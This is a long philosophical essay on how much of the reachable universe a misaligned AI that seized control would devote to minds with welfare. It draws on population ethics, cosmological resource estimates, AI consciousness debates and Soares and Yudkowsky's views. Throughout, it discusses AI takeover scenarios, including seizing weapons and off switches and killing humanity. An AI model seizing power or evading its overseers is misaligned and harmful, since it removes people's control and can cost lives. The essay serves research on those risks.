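# How much of the reachable universe a misaligned AI would devote to minds with welfare

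## The question and the ideas it rests on

Suppose that an AI system with goals its makers never intended ends up controlling everything that people now control. It could send machines to other stars and then to other galaxies, and those machines could physically reach billions of galaxies before the expansion of space carried the rest out of range. The AI might use some of the matter there to run minds that enjoy their lives, and some to build telescopes, weapons or computers that prove theorems. It might leave much of the matter unused. Estimates of how much it would devote to those minds range from almost nothing to about as much as humans would.

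The reachable resources are the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever get to and use. The allocation share is the fraction of those resources used to run minds with welfare.

### Takeover, minds and welfare

A misaligned AI is an AI whose goals differ from those its makers intended. For example, a developer might train a system to help with medical research and get one that cares only about the score its trainers used to grade it. A takeover happens when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power, against human intentions and by some means other than honest trade. Quietly seizing the data centres, the weapons and the off switches would count as a takeover, but growing rich by selling people things they want would not. Both definitions allow for a wide range of goals. An AI whose goals are far from what its makers intended could still value company, pleasure or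 something a human would recognise as beauty, or it could want only more computer chips.

A welfare-bearing mind is a being whose life can go well or badly for it, such as a dog but presumably not a thermostat. Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, call much the same thing a "welfare subject", meaning an entity that has morally significant interests and that others can benefit or harm. Plants don't count. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, grant that growing is in some sense good for a plant but deny that this gives the plant wellbeing.

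A digital mind is a mind that has welfare and runs on a computer. A working simulation of a particular person's brain would be one if that person still had good days and bad days in the simulation. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) uses the term more loosely, identifying digital minds by observable traits, such as steady goals, a stable personality, and the ability to learn, and leaving open whether they experience anything. That definition suits Shiller's forecast of how many such systems will exist by 2050. It doesn't work for adding up welfare, because a system could have every trait on the list and feel nothing.

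On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, whoever has it. Two galaxies of contented beings are better than one, a miserable being lowers the total, and a contented machine counts as much as an equally contented human. Someone who holds this view can't judge how bad an AI takeover would be only by what happens to humans. Human deaths would count, but so would the welfare of any minds that existed in the galaxies afterwards, and those minds could vastly outnumber humans.

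Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, contrasts the total view with a "person-affecting" utilitarianism, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will come to exist. If nobody alive today survives long enough to use the galaxies, then on that view sudden extinction would deprive each living person of perhaps 40 years of life. That is an enormous disaster, but Bostrom puts it in the same range as world poverty or disease, and the unused galaxies don't make it worse. He also notes that one can care about the galaxies without being a strict utilitarian. Value may lie in relationships, character or beauty, as long as a good life doesn't count for less because many others exist or because it comes late.

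Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI takeover need not meet the first condition, because the AI is itself a kind of Earth-originating intelligence. On the total view, which values an outcome by the sum of the welfare in it, whether a takeover meets the second condition depends heavily on how much of the reachable universe the AI would devote to minds with welfare.

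Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and the answer affects which AIs have welfare. Under experience theories, of which hedonism is the best known, welfare depends on how a life feels from the inside, so a being that feels nothing has none. Under desire theories, it depends on getting what one wants. Objective-list theories add goods such as knowledge or friendship, which benefit people whether or not they want or enjoy them. All these theories usually imply that humans and dogs have welfare, since both want things and feel things. But software might want things without feeling anything, in which case it could have welfare under a desire theory but not under an experience theory.

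Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss a small simulated town whose residents are language agents, programs that combine a language model with a system for remembering and planning. One agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. On a widely held account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On that account, the agent wanted a party, and on a desire theory, a successful party was good for it. On an experience theory, the party was good for the agent only if the party or the planning felt like something to it.

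Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that such agents have wellbeing, and would have it even without consciousness. One objection is that satisfying a desire may not benefit an agent that feels nothing. Another is that their account of desire may be wrong. On a rival account, wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure when it seems to happen, so a program that feels no pleasure has no desires to satisfy. Long and colleagues don't choose between these positions. They treat consciousness and "robust agency" (roughly, sufficiently rich planning and reasoning) as separate routes by which AI systems might come to matter morally, and they claim only a realistic possibility for each.

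The allocation share can depend heavily on which theory of welfare is correct. If a galaxy were full of computers running agents that feel nothing but get exactly what they want, the share there would be close to one on a desire theory and zero on an experience theory. Most of the argument over what an AI would do with the galaxies assumes that welfare requires consciousness.

### How much is within reach

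Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that nothing leaving Earth today could ever affect a galaxy that is now more than 16.5 billion light years away. The expansion of space is accelerating, so even light leaving today would never reach a galaxy beyond that distance. About 20 billion galaxies lie within it, less than 5% of those in the observable universe, and they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

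The figure assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If that density changed enough, the limit could disappear. The figure also leaves out alien civilizations, which might have claimed some of the galaxies first.

The upper limit of about 20 billion galaxies assumes travel at the speed of light. A ship that kept up half that speed would get half as far in every direction and so reach an eighth of the volume, or about 2.5 billion galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives a much lower number for a launch at half the speed of light, 116 million. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast and are slowed by the expansion of space, so they cover about 4 billion light years and reach an eighth of the volume that Ord's ship does, which covers 8 billion because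 it keeps boosting itself back up to speed. Armstrong and Sandberg also count only bright galaxies, so they assume less than half as many galaxies per unit of volume as Ord. At 80% of light speed they get 762 million galaxies, and at 99% they get 4.13 billion.

Sending probes to distant galaxies would take very little of the energy available to an AI that had taken over, whatever it wanted there. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a self-copying machine weighing 30 grams, plus the rocket it needs to slow down on arrival. A swarm of solar collectors, built by taking the planet Mercury apart, powers the fixed launchers that fire the probes. In the most energy-intensive version with these machines, sending at least one probe to every galaxy within range uses about six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne machines, it uses as much as 11,400 years of that output, which is still very little on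 a cosmic scale. The scheme needs capable AI, self-replicating machinery and full automation, all of which an AI that had taken over might well have.

It is far less certain how much of the matter anyone could use once there. Ord points out that 98% of it is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to handle, or plasma spread very thinly between the galaxies. The amount of usable energy is just as uncertain. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter falling towards a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as energy, which would be useful only if someone could collect it. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy in colder surroundings, so a civilization that waited 500 billion years for the universe to cool might get a trillion times as much computing from the same fuel. Ord treats the trillionfold gain as an upper bound, since hardware may not work anywhere near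 such temperatures.

Estimates of how many lives are possible require further assumptions. Bostrom considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the local collection of galaxies, and puts it at 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion biological humans, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. For simulated people, he supposes that computers built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a human brain takes at most 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster, or about 10³⁸ lives every century. The estimate for simulated people assumes that simulated brains would have experiences as real ones do, and it depends on engineering that existed only in theory when he wrote.

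Ord's star count is a hundred million to ten billion times Bostrom's. Scaling up by that ratio gives room for 10³¹ to 10³³ biological humans at once in the region that a civilization could reach by travelling at close to the speed of light.

Totals over all of time are even larger. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom estimated that physics would permit at least 10³⁵ human lives, assuming that a tenth of the stars within range have a habitable planet with a billion people on it for a billion years. Counting digital people raised the figure to at least 10⁵⁸. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, instead estimates how many lives to expect, accounting for the chance that humanity never leaves Earth, and gets about 10³⁰, or 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions. Most of those lives are also digital.

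These estimates differ by dozens of orders of magnitude, too much to rely on any one of them. Much of this uncertainty cancels out of the allocation share because it is a fraction. An AI and a human civilization would also face the same expanding universe and the same hard-to-use plasma. The relevant comparison is with the human benchmark, the value to expect if humans, or successors they choose, control the same resources.

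Timing hardly affects that comparison. Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume, so a million-year head start is worth only about 0.02%. How an owner uses each galaxy matters far more than how soon it gets there. How far an AI expands does matter, though, because one that filled the Solar System with happy people and never left it would have an allocation share of practically zero.

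### Three questions that get run together

People arguing about AI takeover often conflate three questions: whether an AI can be conscious at all, whether the AIs that take over would be conscious, and how much of the universe they would give to conscious life. Answering yes to the first does not settle the third, though it can easily seem to.

The answers to the first two questions don't settle the allocation share. Suppose a conscious AI controls the Milky Way, which has about 250 billion stars. Its mind runs on the output of one star, and the others power something that feels nothing. The answer to the first two questions is yes, but the allocation share in that galaxy is about four parts in a trillion. Training could also leave an AI that has no inner life with the aim of multiplying happy people. That may be unlikely, but a system doesn't have to feel anything to pursue a goal about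 feelings. In that case, the share could be close to one even though the answer to the second question is no.

If computers can't be conscious, an AI could still raise biological creatures, so the share of resources it devotes to minds with welfare could still be anything from none to all. But the maximum number of good lives those resources could support would be lower. On Bostrom's figures for the supercluster, it would fall from 10³⁸ minds at a time to 10²³.

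The three answers aren't wholly independent. An AI that has experiences may be more likely to care about experience in general. If so, a yes to the second question should raise the estimate for the third. The size of the increase depends on how AIs acquire their goals, which a theory of consciousness does not address.

The allocation share also has two parts. The deliberate share goes to welfare-bearing minds because the AI wants them to exist or to fare well. The by-product share goes to minds that exist only because they do useful work for some other goal. For example, an AI might want to prove as many theorems as it can and also be mildly fond of humans. It sets aside one star system for their descendants, which is its deliberate share, and everywhere else it runs trillions of programs that do mathematics. If doing mathematics at that level brings consciousness with it, all of those programs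 belong to the by-product share, which is then much larger than the deliberate share. Shiller describes a modest version of this in the human economy of the next few decades, where large numbers of digital minds may each contribute a little to some large project if computing power is plentiful enough.

A change in what the AI cares about could raise or eliminate the deliberate share. The by-product share depends instead on whether the most efficient way to get the work done involves a mind that feels anything, and an AI that found an unconscious method would have no reason to keep the conscious one. The lives may also differ in quality. An AI that wants its humans to fare well has a reason to make their lives good, but one that only wants theorems just has a reason to make its mathematicians productive, and they might be happy, wretched or neither. A large by-product share could therefore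 come with a low or even negative welfare density (the welfare that each unit of resources produces, measured against the best achievable use).

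## Why the share matters more than whether some AIs are conscious

On the total view, the value of a takeover future fits into a short formula. Multiply the deliberate share and the by-product share each by its own welfare density, add the two results, and scale the sum by what the resources could produce at best:

V = R × (deliberate share × its welfare density + by-product share × its welfare density)

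V is the total welfare from the AI's use of the reachable resources. R is the welfare those resources would produce if all of them went to the best achievable use. The shares are fractions of all resources used over the whole future, so a crowd of minds that runs for only a century has a share near zero. A welfare density of 1 means the best achievable use, 0 means lives in which good and bad cancel out, and a negative density means lives worse than nothing. If everything goes to the best use, the bracket equals 1 and V = R. If everything goes to unconscious machines, such as telescopes, V is zero.

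Suppose an AI gives 1% of its resources to blissful minds, with a welfare density of 1, and 20% to mildly miserable workers, with a density of −0.1. The blissful minds add 0.01R and the workers subtract 0.02R, so V is −0.01R, which is worse than an empty universe. This is true even though about a fifth of the resources run conscious minds and the AI treats some of them well. Densities could also fall below −1 if the worst lives are more bad than the best lives are good.

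Current human lives probably come nowhere near a density of 1. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans can only live so long and feel so much joy, and that they need a complicated set of conditions to flourish. A machine mind might escape all of those limits. They call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) expect value per unit of resources to be fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than almost all the others. Some of their evidence comes from a preliminary survey in which more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's ratings of their own best moments are weak evidence about minds nobody has built, but they suggest that happy lives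 can differ a lot in density.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on another. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03, and a future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034.

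### A trillion minds against a billionth of the resources

Suppose a trillion AIs take over, all of them conscious and contented, and each lives for a century. That makes 10¹² good lives, which is generous compared with current forecasts. *Futures with Digital Minds* reports an early 2025 survey of 67 experts, many of whom expected rapid growth once the first digital mind existed. They thought that within a decade digital minds might together have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans.

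Suppose instead that the AI spends one part in a billion of the reachable resources on good lives and the rest on things that feel nothing. Newberry estimates that the reachable universe could support about 10⁵⁴ digital lives. He assumes that a digital mind needs 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, and that 1% of starlight powers such minds for about a trillion years. A billionth of 10⁵⁴ is 10⁴⁵ lives, which is 33 orders of magnitude more than the first total.

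The estimate of R changes the size of the gap but not its direction. With Bostrom's 10³⁵ biological lives in place of Newberry's figure, a billionth is 10²⁶ lives, and the gap shrinks to 14 orders of magnitude. With his 10⁵⁸ digital lives, it grows to 37. Making each of the trillion AIs a million times better off than one of Newberry's digital people would narrow the gap by only six orders of magnitude.

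By Newberry's figures, even 1% of the Sun's output could run about 10²³ digital minds at once. Together, they would have a trillion centuries of experience in about three hundredths of a second.

The question "are AIs conscious?" is usually about AIs like the trillion conscious ones in this example. Even if they were the smartest and most sensitive beings that ever lived, their own welfare would barely change V.

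A bigger share doesn't always produce more welfare, though. An AI that spends 0.1% of the resources on minds at full density produces 0.001 × 1 × R = 0.001R, while one that spends 1% at a density of 1% produces 0.01 × 0.01 × R = 0.0001R. The first produces ten times as much welfare from a tenth of the resources. Total welfare depends on the share times the density, so people who argue over the share alone are in effect assuming that the densities are similar.

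### How far each uncertainty can move the answer

Nobody knows whether computers can have welfare or what an AI would do with the galaxies, so we use the expected value of V, which is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability.

Two people who disagree only about AI consciousness might put the chance that the minds in question could have any welfare at 20% and 80%. The second person's expected V would then be four times the first's. If they instead disagreed only about the share, with one expecting the AI to devote a tenth of the resources to good lives and the other expecting a billionth, their expected values of V would differ by a factor of 100 million.

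It is easy to imagine scenarios with shares this far apart. An AI with a slight fondness for humans might leave them one star out of the 10²¹ or more within reach, or it might leave them the Milky Way, which Moorhouse and MacAskill count as one 20-billionth of what is reachable. It might put 0.1% into a project it likes, or it might care about happy minds above all else. We can't immediately dismiss any of these scenarios, and their shares span more than twenty orders of magnitude.

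This argument is a little unfair because it compares a moderate disagreement about consciousness with an extreme one about the share. A philosopher who gives computer consciousness a one-in-a-million chance differs from an optimist by a factor of nearly a million. The argument works only for people whose probabilities are somewhere in the middle, as many experts' seem to be. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, the median respondent gave a 90% chance that a computer system capable of subjective experience is possible in principle. The survey's estimates that one will exist were 20% by 2030 and 65% by 2100.

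The factor of four is also based on the assumption that whether an AI is conscious is independent of the share it would devote to minds with welfare. If conscious AIs are more likely to care about experience, the factor could be larger.

Whether AIs can be conscious also matters, because if nothing the AI builds can have welfare, V is zero no matter how much of the universe it fills with minds meant to be happy. A well-meaning AI with a false theory of consciousness could use all its resources to simulate people who feel nothing, and its allocation share in the formula would be zero. The survey's 90% is the most relevant of its figures here, because an AI with billions of years ahead of it has time to build whatever is possible in principle.

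Even if computers can't be conscious, an AI could still create minds with welfare if it could raise biological creatures. If those were the only such minds, R would be about a billion times smaller on Newberry's figures. Most of the by-product share would presumably vanish too, since an AI would have little reason to use living brains for its mathematics if unconscious computers could do it.

The second limit on the range argument is more serious. Expected value depends mostly on the chance that the share is large. A 10% chance that the AI devotes everything to the best use would by itself contribute 0.1R. Whether the share in the other 90% of cases is one in a thousand or one in a billion would then make almost no difference, even though the first is a million times larger. The table shows how this changes as the chance of devoting everything falls, with all densities set to 1.

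| Chance that the AI devotes everything | Expected V if the share is otherwise one in a thousand | Expected V if the share is otherwise one in a billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1009R | 0.1000000009R | 1.009 |
| 0.1% | 0.001999R | 0.001000001R | about 2 |
| 0 | 0.001R | 0.000000001R | 1,000,000 |

For someone in the top row, the dispute over small shares changes the answer by less than 1%, while going from 20% to 80% on consciousness quadruples it. That person should spend more time on consciousness than on whether an AI that leaves humans only a small share would leave them a star or a thousand galaxies. The dispute over small shares matters much only to someone who has nearly ruled out large ones.

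So the most likely share is a poor guide to expected V. An AI could be 90% likely to devote almost nothing to good lives and still leave an expected V of a tenth of R. The most important question about the share is therefore how probable a large one is. Estimates of that probability can easily differ by more than a factor of four, since one person might say 30% and another 0.01%, but there is no obvious way for them to span twenty orders of magnitude.

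People often group AI takeover with extinction. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) gives human extinction and misaligned AI takeover as examples of "roughly zero-value futures". On the total view, takeover has roughly zero expected value only if the AI is very unlikely to devote a large share of the reachable universe to minds with welfare at a good density, or if enough misery elsewhere cancels out the value of doing so. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction more carefully, as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor taking its place. By that definition, whether an AI that killed everyone had caused extinction would depend on what it did afterwards.

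### Where the conclusion depends on adding up lives

The reasoning so far treats the value of a population as a sum. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a view additive if it assigns each being a value that depends only on that being's welfare and then adds up those values. On such a view, the value of a population is the sum of n(w) × f(w) over all welfare levels w, where n(w) is the number of beings at level w and f(w) is the value of each. On the total view, f(w) = w.

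Two other families of views are also additive. Prioritarians care more about a gain to someone badly off than about an equal gain to someone well off, so their f rises less steeply as w increases. On a critical-level view, f(w) = w − c, so adding a life improves the world only if its welfare is above a level c, which is usually positive. On all of these views, twice as many minds of the same kind make twice the difference, so the share still matters.

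On a critical-level view, however, a larger by-product share can be worse than a smaller one. If the critical level is 2 and the AI runs workers who each have a welfare of 1, every worker makes the world worse, even though each has a life worth living. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that a future of happy but very short-lived beings could have negative value on such a view, because each life contains so little welfare. Digital workers that run for one task and then shut down are a clear example of such beings.

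On the average view, a population's value depends on its average welfare, not its size. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 1. One option raises everyone to 2. Another leaves them as they are and adds some number of new people at 1.5. On the total view, adding people is better once there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. On the average view, adding people is never better, because the average stays below 1.5 however many are added. If the AI's minds were the only ones in existence, a galaxy of them would be as good as a billion galaxies of equally happy ones.

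The AI's minds would not be the only ones, of course. Tarsney and Thomas show what happens when there is also a large background population, meaning beings who exist whatever we do, such as past animals or distant aliens. Suppose the background contains B beings with an average welfare of c, and the AI adds N beings with an average welfare of a. The overall average is

c + N × (a − c) / (N + B)

If B is much larger than N, changing N hardly affects the denominator. The average then rises almost in proportion to N × (a − c), which is what a critical-level view would give with its critical level set at c. So if the background is large enough, someone who holds the average view should rank takeover futures in nearly the same way as someone who adds up welfare above c.

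Life on Earth is too small a background population for the share to make much difference to average welfare. Even if 10¹⁹ animals had been alive at every moment for four billion years, with a new generation every month, there would have been only about 5 × 10²⁹ lives. On Newberry's figures, a billionth of the reachable resources would support 10⁴⁵ lives. The average would then almost equal the welfare of the AI's minds, and devoting a billion times more resources to them would barely change it. The share matters again only if there are vastly more beings elsewhere, which may well be the case. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on leading cosmological theories the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which could be infinite, and they think it very likely that the rest contains a vast number of alien civilizations.

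Variable-value views lie between total and average views. On these views, each extra life adds less value as the population grows, and the total value approaches a limit. Tarsney and Thomas prove that these views also come to resemble a critical-level view when the background population is large enough. The size required depends on how quickly the value of extra lives falls, so there is no general threshold.

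Some people who worry about the arithmetic of huge numbers also think value itself has an upper limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the appeal of this view with a choice between two options. The first is a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people live wonderful, free lives in and around the Solar System. The second is a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. If value rises in proportion to resources, the gamble is vastly better, since even a whole galaxy is worth only one 20-billionth of the best future. Many people would refuse the gamble, and they may also feel uneasy about letting a small chance of an enormous share determine how bad a takeover would be.

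If value has a ceiling, how much the share matters depends on what the ceiling applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains far more than Earth's descendants could ever affect, then humans or their AIs can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, value rises almost in proportion to the share, as it would without a ceiling. If the ceiling applies only to what comes from Earth, a modest share may be enough to get close to it. Suppose the value of N good lives is N / (N + 10²⁰) of the maximum, so that 10²⁰ lives get halfway to the ceiling. If all of an AI's resources could support 10⁵⁴ good lives, a billionth of them could support 10⁴⁵, which would be almost exactly as valuable.

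But that holds only if nothing bad happens in the other galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is more natural to apply separate limits to good things and bad things and then combine the results. In that case, an AI that spent 99% of its resources on bliss and a billionth on misery would reach both limits, and if the limits were equal, the two would cancel out almost exactly. The size of the happy share would hardly matter, while any large population of suffering workers would matter enormously. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit would avoid this, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think that version has serious problems of its own.

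On a person-affecting view, most of V doesn't count, because nobody misses out if the minds that would contribute to it are never created. An AI that left the people alive now one star system and treated them well might do nearly as well on this view as any AI could, even though its deliberate share would be perhaps one part in 10²². Many people who hold this view still think it is wrong to create miserable lives, so they would consider a negative welfare density very serious.

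The total view also counts the people who would be killed or disempowered, but they number fewer than 10¹⁰, while a billionth of the resources could support 10⁴⁵ lives. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* objects that this kind of reasoning would require utilitarians to approve of replacing humanity with AIs if AIs turned out to be far better than humans at converting resources into pleasure. Most people find that conclusion appalling. A utilitarian can reply that it may still be true, or that humans could build such minds themselves without anyone having to die.

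Giving existing people extra weight in the sum barely changes the result. If each of them counted as much as a million future minds, all eight billion would still count for less than 10¹⁶ future minds. Their deaths could decide the matter only if they mattered in a way the sum leaves out, for instance because people have a right not to be killed that no benefit to others can outweigh. Someone who holds such a view can still accept the formula because, as Moorhouse and MacAskill observe, one can rank outcomes by value without thinking that one should always bring about the best. They could agree that an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxies with happy minds would leave a better universe than an empty one, and still hold that nobody may build it. The share would matter to them only in narrower choices, such as which of two takeovers to guard against more heavily when both would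 kill everyone.

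## The view that almost nothing would go to such minds

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) to turn the reachable universe into a wasteland. In a 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger helped him write, he sorts possible futures into seven classes and estimates how likely each is, depending on who takes control. For misaligned AI, he puts the odds of "Conscious Meh" to "Unconscious Meh" at 1 to 9 and gives every other class less than a 0.5% chance.

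| Class | What it covers | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | 14% | about 1% | near 0 |
| Weak Utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious civilizations of merely human minds | 68% | about 3% | near 0 |
| Pretty Good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% | about 40% | near 0 |
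| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% | about 20% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% | about 30% | 90% |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% | about 5% | near 0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

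The column for humans covers a case that Soares finds unrealistic, in which people never build superintelligence and nobody from elsewhere displaces them. The column for aliens covers a takeover by a random species that has managed to make its own AI do what it wants. Those figures are approximate because they come from working backwards from a mixture he gives, in which humans keep control 20% of the time, aliens take over 50% of the time, and misaligned AI built by aliens does so the other 30%. Soares warns that all his numbers are "very rough, unstable, and off-the-cuff", and he gives them only because words like "unlikely" would be even less informative.

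His classes rank futures by value in a broad sense, not by welfare alone. He thinks people might decide on reflection that a galaxy of unconscious aliens with an amazing history and a strange culture is good, and he guesses that aliens of roughly that kind are the most common. So much of the 40% he assigns to "Pretty Good" futures under aliens may be for futures with no welfare at all.

Soares's odds for misaligned AI also allow more expected welfare than they seem to. "Conscious Meh" is a wide class that would include an AI that spent half its resources on fairly happy human lives and half on machines that feel nothing. If such lives have a welfare density of 1%, a 10% chance of Conscious Meh could add nearly 0.1 × 0.01 × R = 0.001R. A 0.4% chance of Strong Utopia would also count as near zero, but it would add about 0.004R if value and welfare go together. Both amounts are far more than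 a billionth of R. The view that a takeover has almost no expected welfare therefore requires that the chance of a large share going to minds with welfare be far below 0.4%, and that the conscious futures be thinly populated. Soares's talk of a wasteland suggests that he believes both, but his odds alone don't commit him to either.

### Intelligence without experience

Soares argues that something can steer the world powerfully without feeling anything. He imagines a time machine that performs a random sequence of actions and then checks for some outcome, such as a universe full of paperclips. If the outcome hasn't happened, the machine resets time and tries another random sequence. The only history that continues is one where the actions happened to lead to a universe full of paperclips, presumably by way of self-copying probes that can defend themselves. The machine never plans or learns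 anything, though from outside the result would look like the work of a brilliant planner.

Soares and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, make the same point in *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their example is AIXI, a one-line formula for an ideal reasoner that would need infinite computing power. Nobody can build AIXI or the time machine, so the examples show only that steering without experience is logically possible. A real AI has to find good actions by thinking, with limited time and hardware, and the most efficient way of thinking might involve experience. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that it doesn't, though they say they aren't confident.

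Soares also suspects that human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history. He thinks it depends on complicated machinery, including at least one clumsy shortcut that a differently built reasoner would probably lack. He therefore considers intelligent behaviour weak evidence of feeling, and illustrates this by supposing that what matters morally is silently saying "I sneezed" after each sneeze. A dog sneezes for the same ancestral reasons as a person, but that doesn't show that the dog makes the silent remark, which needs extra machinery. Similarly, an AI might solve the same problem as a person without any of the feelings the person has while solving it.

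The analogy shows that Soares's position is coherent but gives little reason to believe it, because feelings might be part of how people solve problems rather than an extra step afterwards. Soares says he isn't presenting the partial model of consciousness behind his estimates, and he sees about a one in four chance that he has made huge mistakes in his thinking about which aliens are conscious.

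Soares is more confident about AI. His credence is around 90% that if someone produced hundreds of random, uncorrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1% of them would be conscious. Most of his doubt is about whether that general claim is true, rather than about each AI separately. On his view, the most likely result for 200 such AIs is that none or one would be conscious, with a much smaller chance that he is wrong about consciousness and a great many would be. If each AI instead had an independent 10% chance of being conscious, about 20 of them would be.

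Because the outcomes are correlated in this way, splitting the galaxies among many misaligned AIs would do little to reduce the chance of an empty universe. The correlation doesn't change the expected number of conscious AIs. If there is a 10% chance that all 200 are conscious, the expected number is 20, the same as if each had a separate 10% chance. The correlation also means that a single discovery about how consciousness works could change the estimate for all of them at once.

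### What evolution produced and training might not

Soares doesn't expect an unconscious AI to want happy people to exist either, because developers don't select AIs the way evolution selected people.

Evolution favoured whatever left descendants over many generations. People ended up with a collection of desires that had helped their ancestors reproduce, including love for their children and the wish for friends, and not just a desire for descendants. Soares calls such desires "shatterings" of the original target. He expects other evolved species to have somewhat similar ones, because they would have gone through a somewhat similar process.

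He suggests that concern for strangers came from a particular mixture of conditions. Our ancestors depended on people outside their families, so they benefited from getting along with them. They weren't clever enough to work out exactly when kindness would benefit them, so they were kind more generally. They also developed too quickly for natural selection to narrow their concern again. People could then extend that concern further as they learned and reflected.

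Soares expects AI developers to select for whatever makes a system smart soonest, for example by rewarding it for doing well at games that seem to demand intelligence. The desires that result could be about almost anything, and he sees little reason for them to include anyone's happiness. He thinks a conscious mind is more likely to end up caring about consciousness, so the guess that AIs won't be conscious strengthens the guess that they won't value conscious lives.

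In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares doubts that developers could make an AI kind by recreating the conditions that made people kind. The hope is that an AI trained among other agents, and rewarded for treating them well, might make kindness one of its core goals. Soares expects that even if developers raised AIs together and rewarded them for proliferating, the differences between AI and biology, and mistakes in setting up the environment, would remove almost all of the benefit.

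All of this generalises from one intelligent species, as Soares admits. It also fits a system that learns by playing games better than one that learns from billions of pages of human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that AIs trained to predict people will probably copy some aspects of human consciousness. A comparison with evolution can't establish whether the AIs will also pick up human concerns and keep them as they grow more capable, because that requires evidence about trained systems.

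### Why a small error might cost everything

Soares's view builds on an older argument from Yudkowsky. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail. Human values have many parts, he argues, and losing just one of them can ruin the result. He gives three examples:

- A mind has nearly all human values except the dislike of boredom, so it replays one perfect experience until the end of time.
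- A mind wants the feelings of love and discovery but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone.
- A mind has every human value except caring about experience, so it makes real discoveries and nobody is there to enjoy them.

In Yudkowsky's view, valuable things exist because something that values them acts to create them, so he doesn't expect them to arise by themselves. An AI that wants paperclips wouldn't notice that its goal was a mistake, because it would judge the goal by how many paperclips it led to.

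The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looks for a general argument behind these examples, and the closest he finds is extremal Goodhart, a version of the idea that a measure stops tracking what people care about once someone optimizes it hard enough. Suppose training leaves an AI wanting as much laughter as possible. Among the people it learned from, more laughter usually meant more happiness, so pursuing laughter would mostly lead to the same actions as pursuing happiness. An AI able to rearrange a galaxy would have far more options, and could fill it with loudspeakers playing laughter. Among all possible arrangements of matter, the one with the most laughter may be no happier than one picked at random, which would contain nobody.

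Carlsmith thinks the argument isn't airtight, because someone still has to explain when and why pursuing one of the two goals fails to achieve the other. This happens with laughter and happiness. But an AI that wanted happy people who all lived under green skies would still make people happy, even though its goal differed from ours. Carlsmith also cites Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's cases involve rather specific kinds of slight difference from human values. Each removes a whole component of those values, so the cases are little guide to what happens when every component is present but slightly wrong.

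The argument may also prove too much, because people differ from one another as well and it gives no threshold below which a difference is safe. Carlsmith imagines utilitarians splitting into groups with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each of which would see the others' ideal universe as worthless. People might escape this problem if they would agree after enough reflection, but that is an empirical claim, and Carlsmith points out that nobody has yet defended it. He thinks plenty of people would do far better than paperclips if they had the universe to themselves. If he is right, a universe can still be valuable despite some differences in goals, and the result with an AI would depend on the size and kind of its differences.

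Yudkowsky and Soares are more tentative in *Losing the Future*, another part of the 2025 supplement. They still hold that the main reason to expect minds in the distant future to have any given feature is that something wants them to have it. An AI that starts out unconscious would probably have no reason to become conscious, and one that starts out conscious might remove its consciousness if it didn't value it. They know of no law that makes gradient descent, the usual method of training an AI, tend to produce a caring mind.

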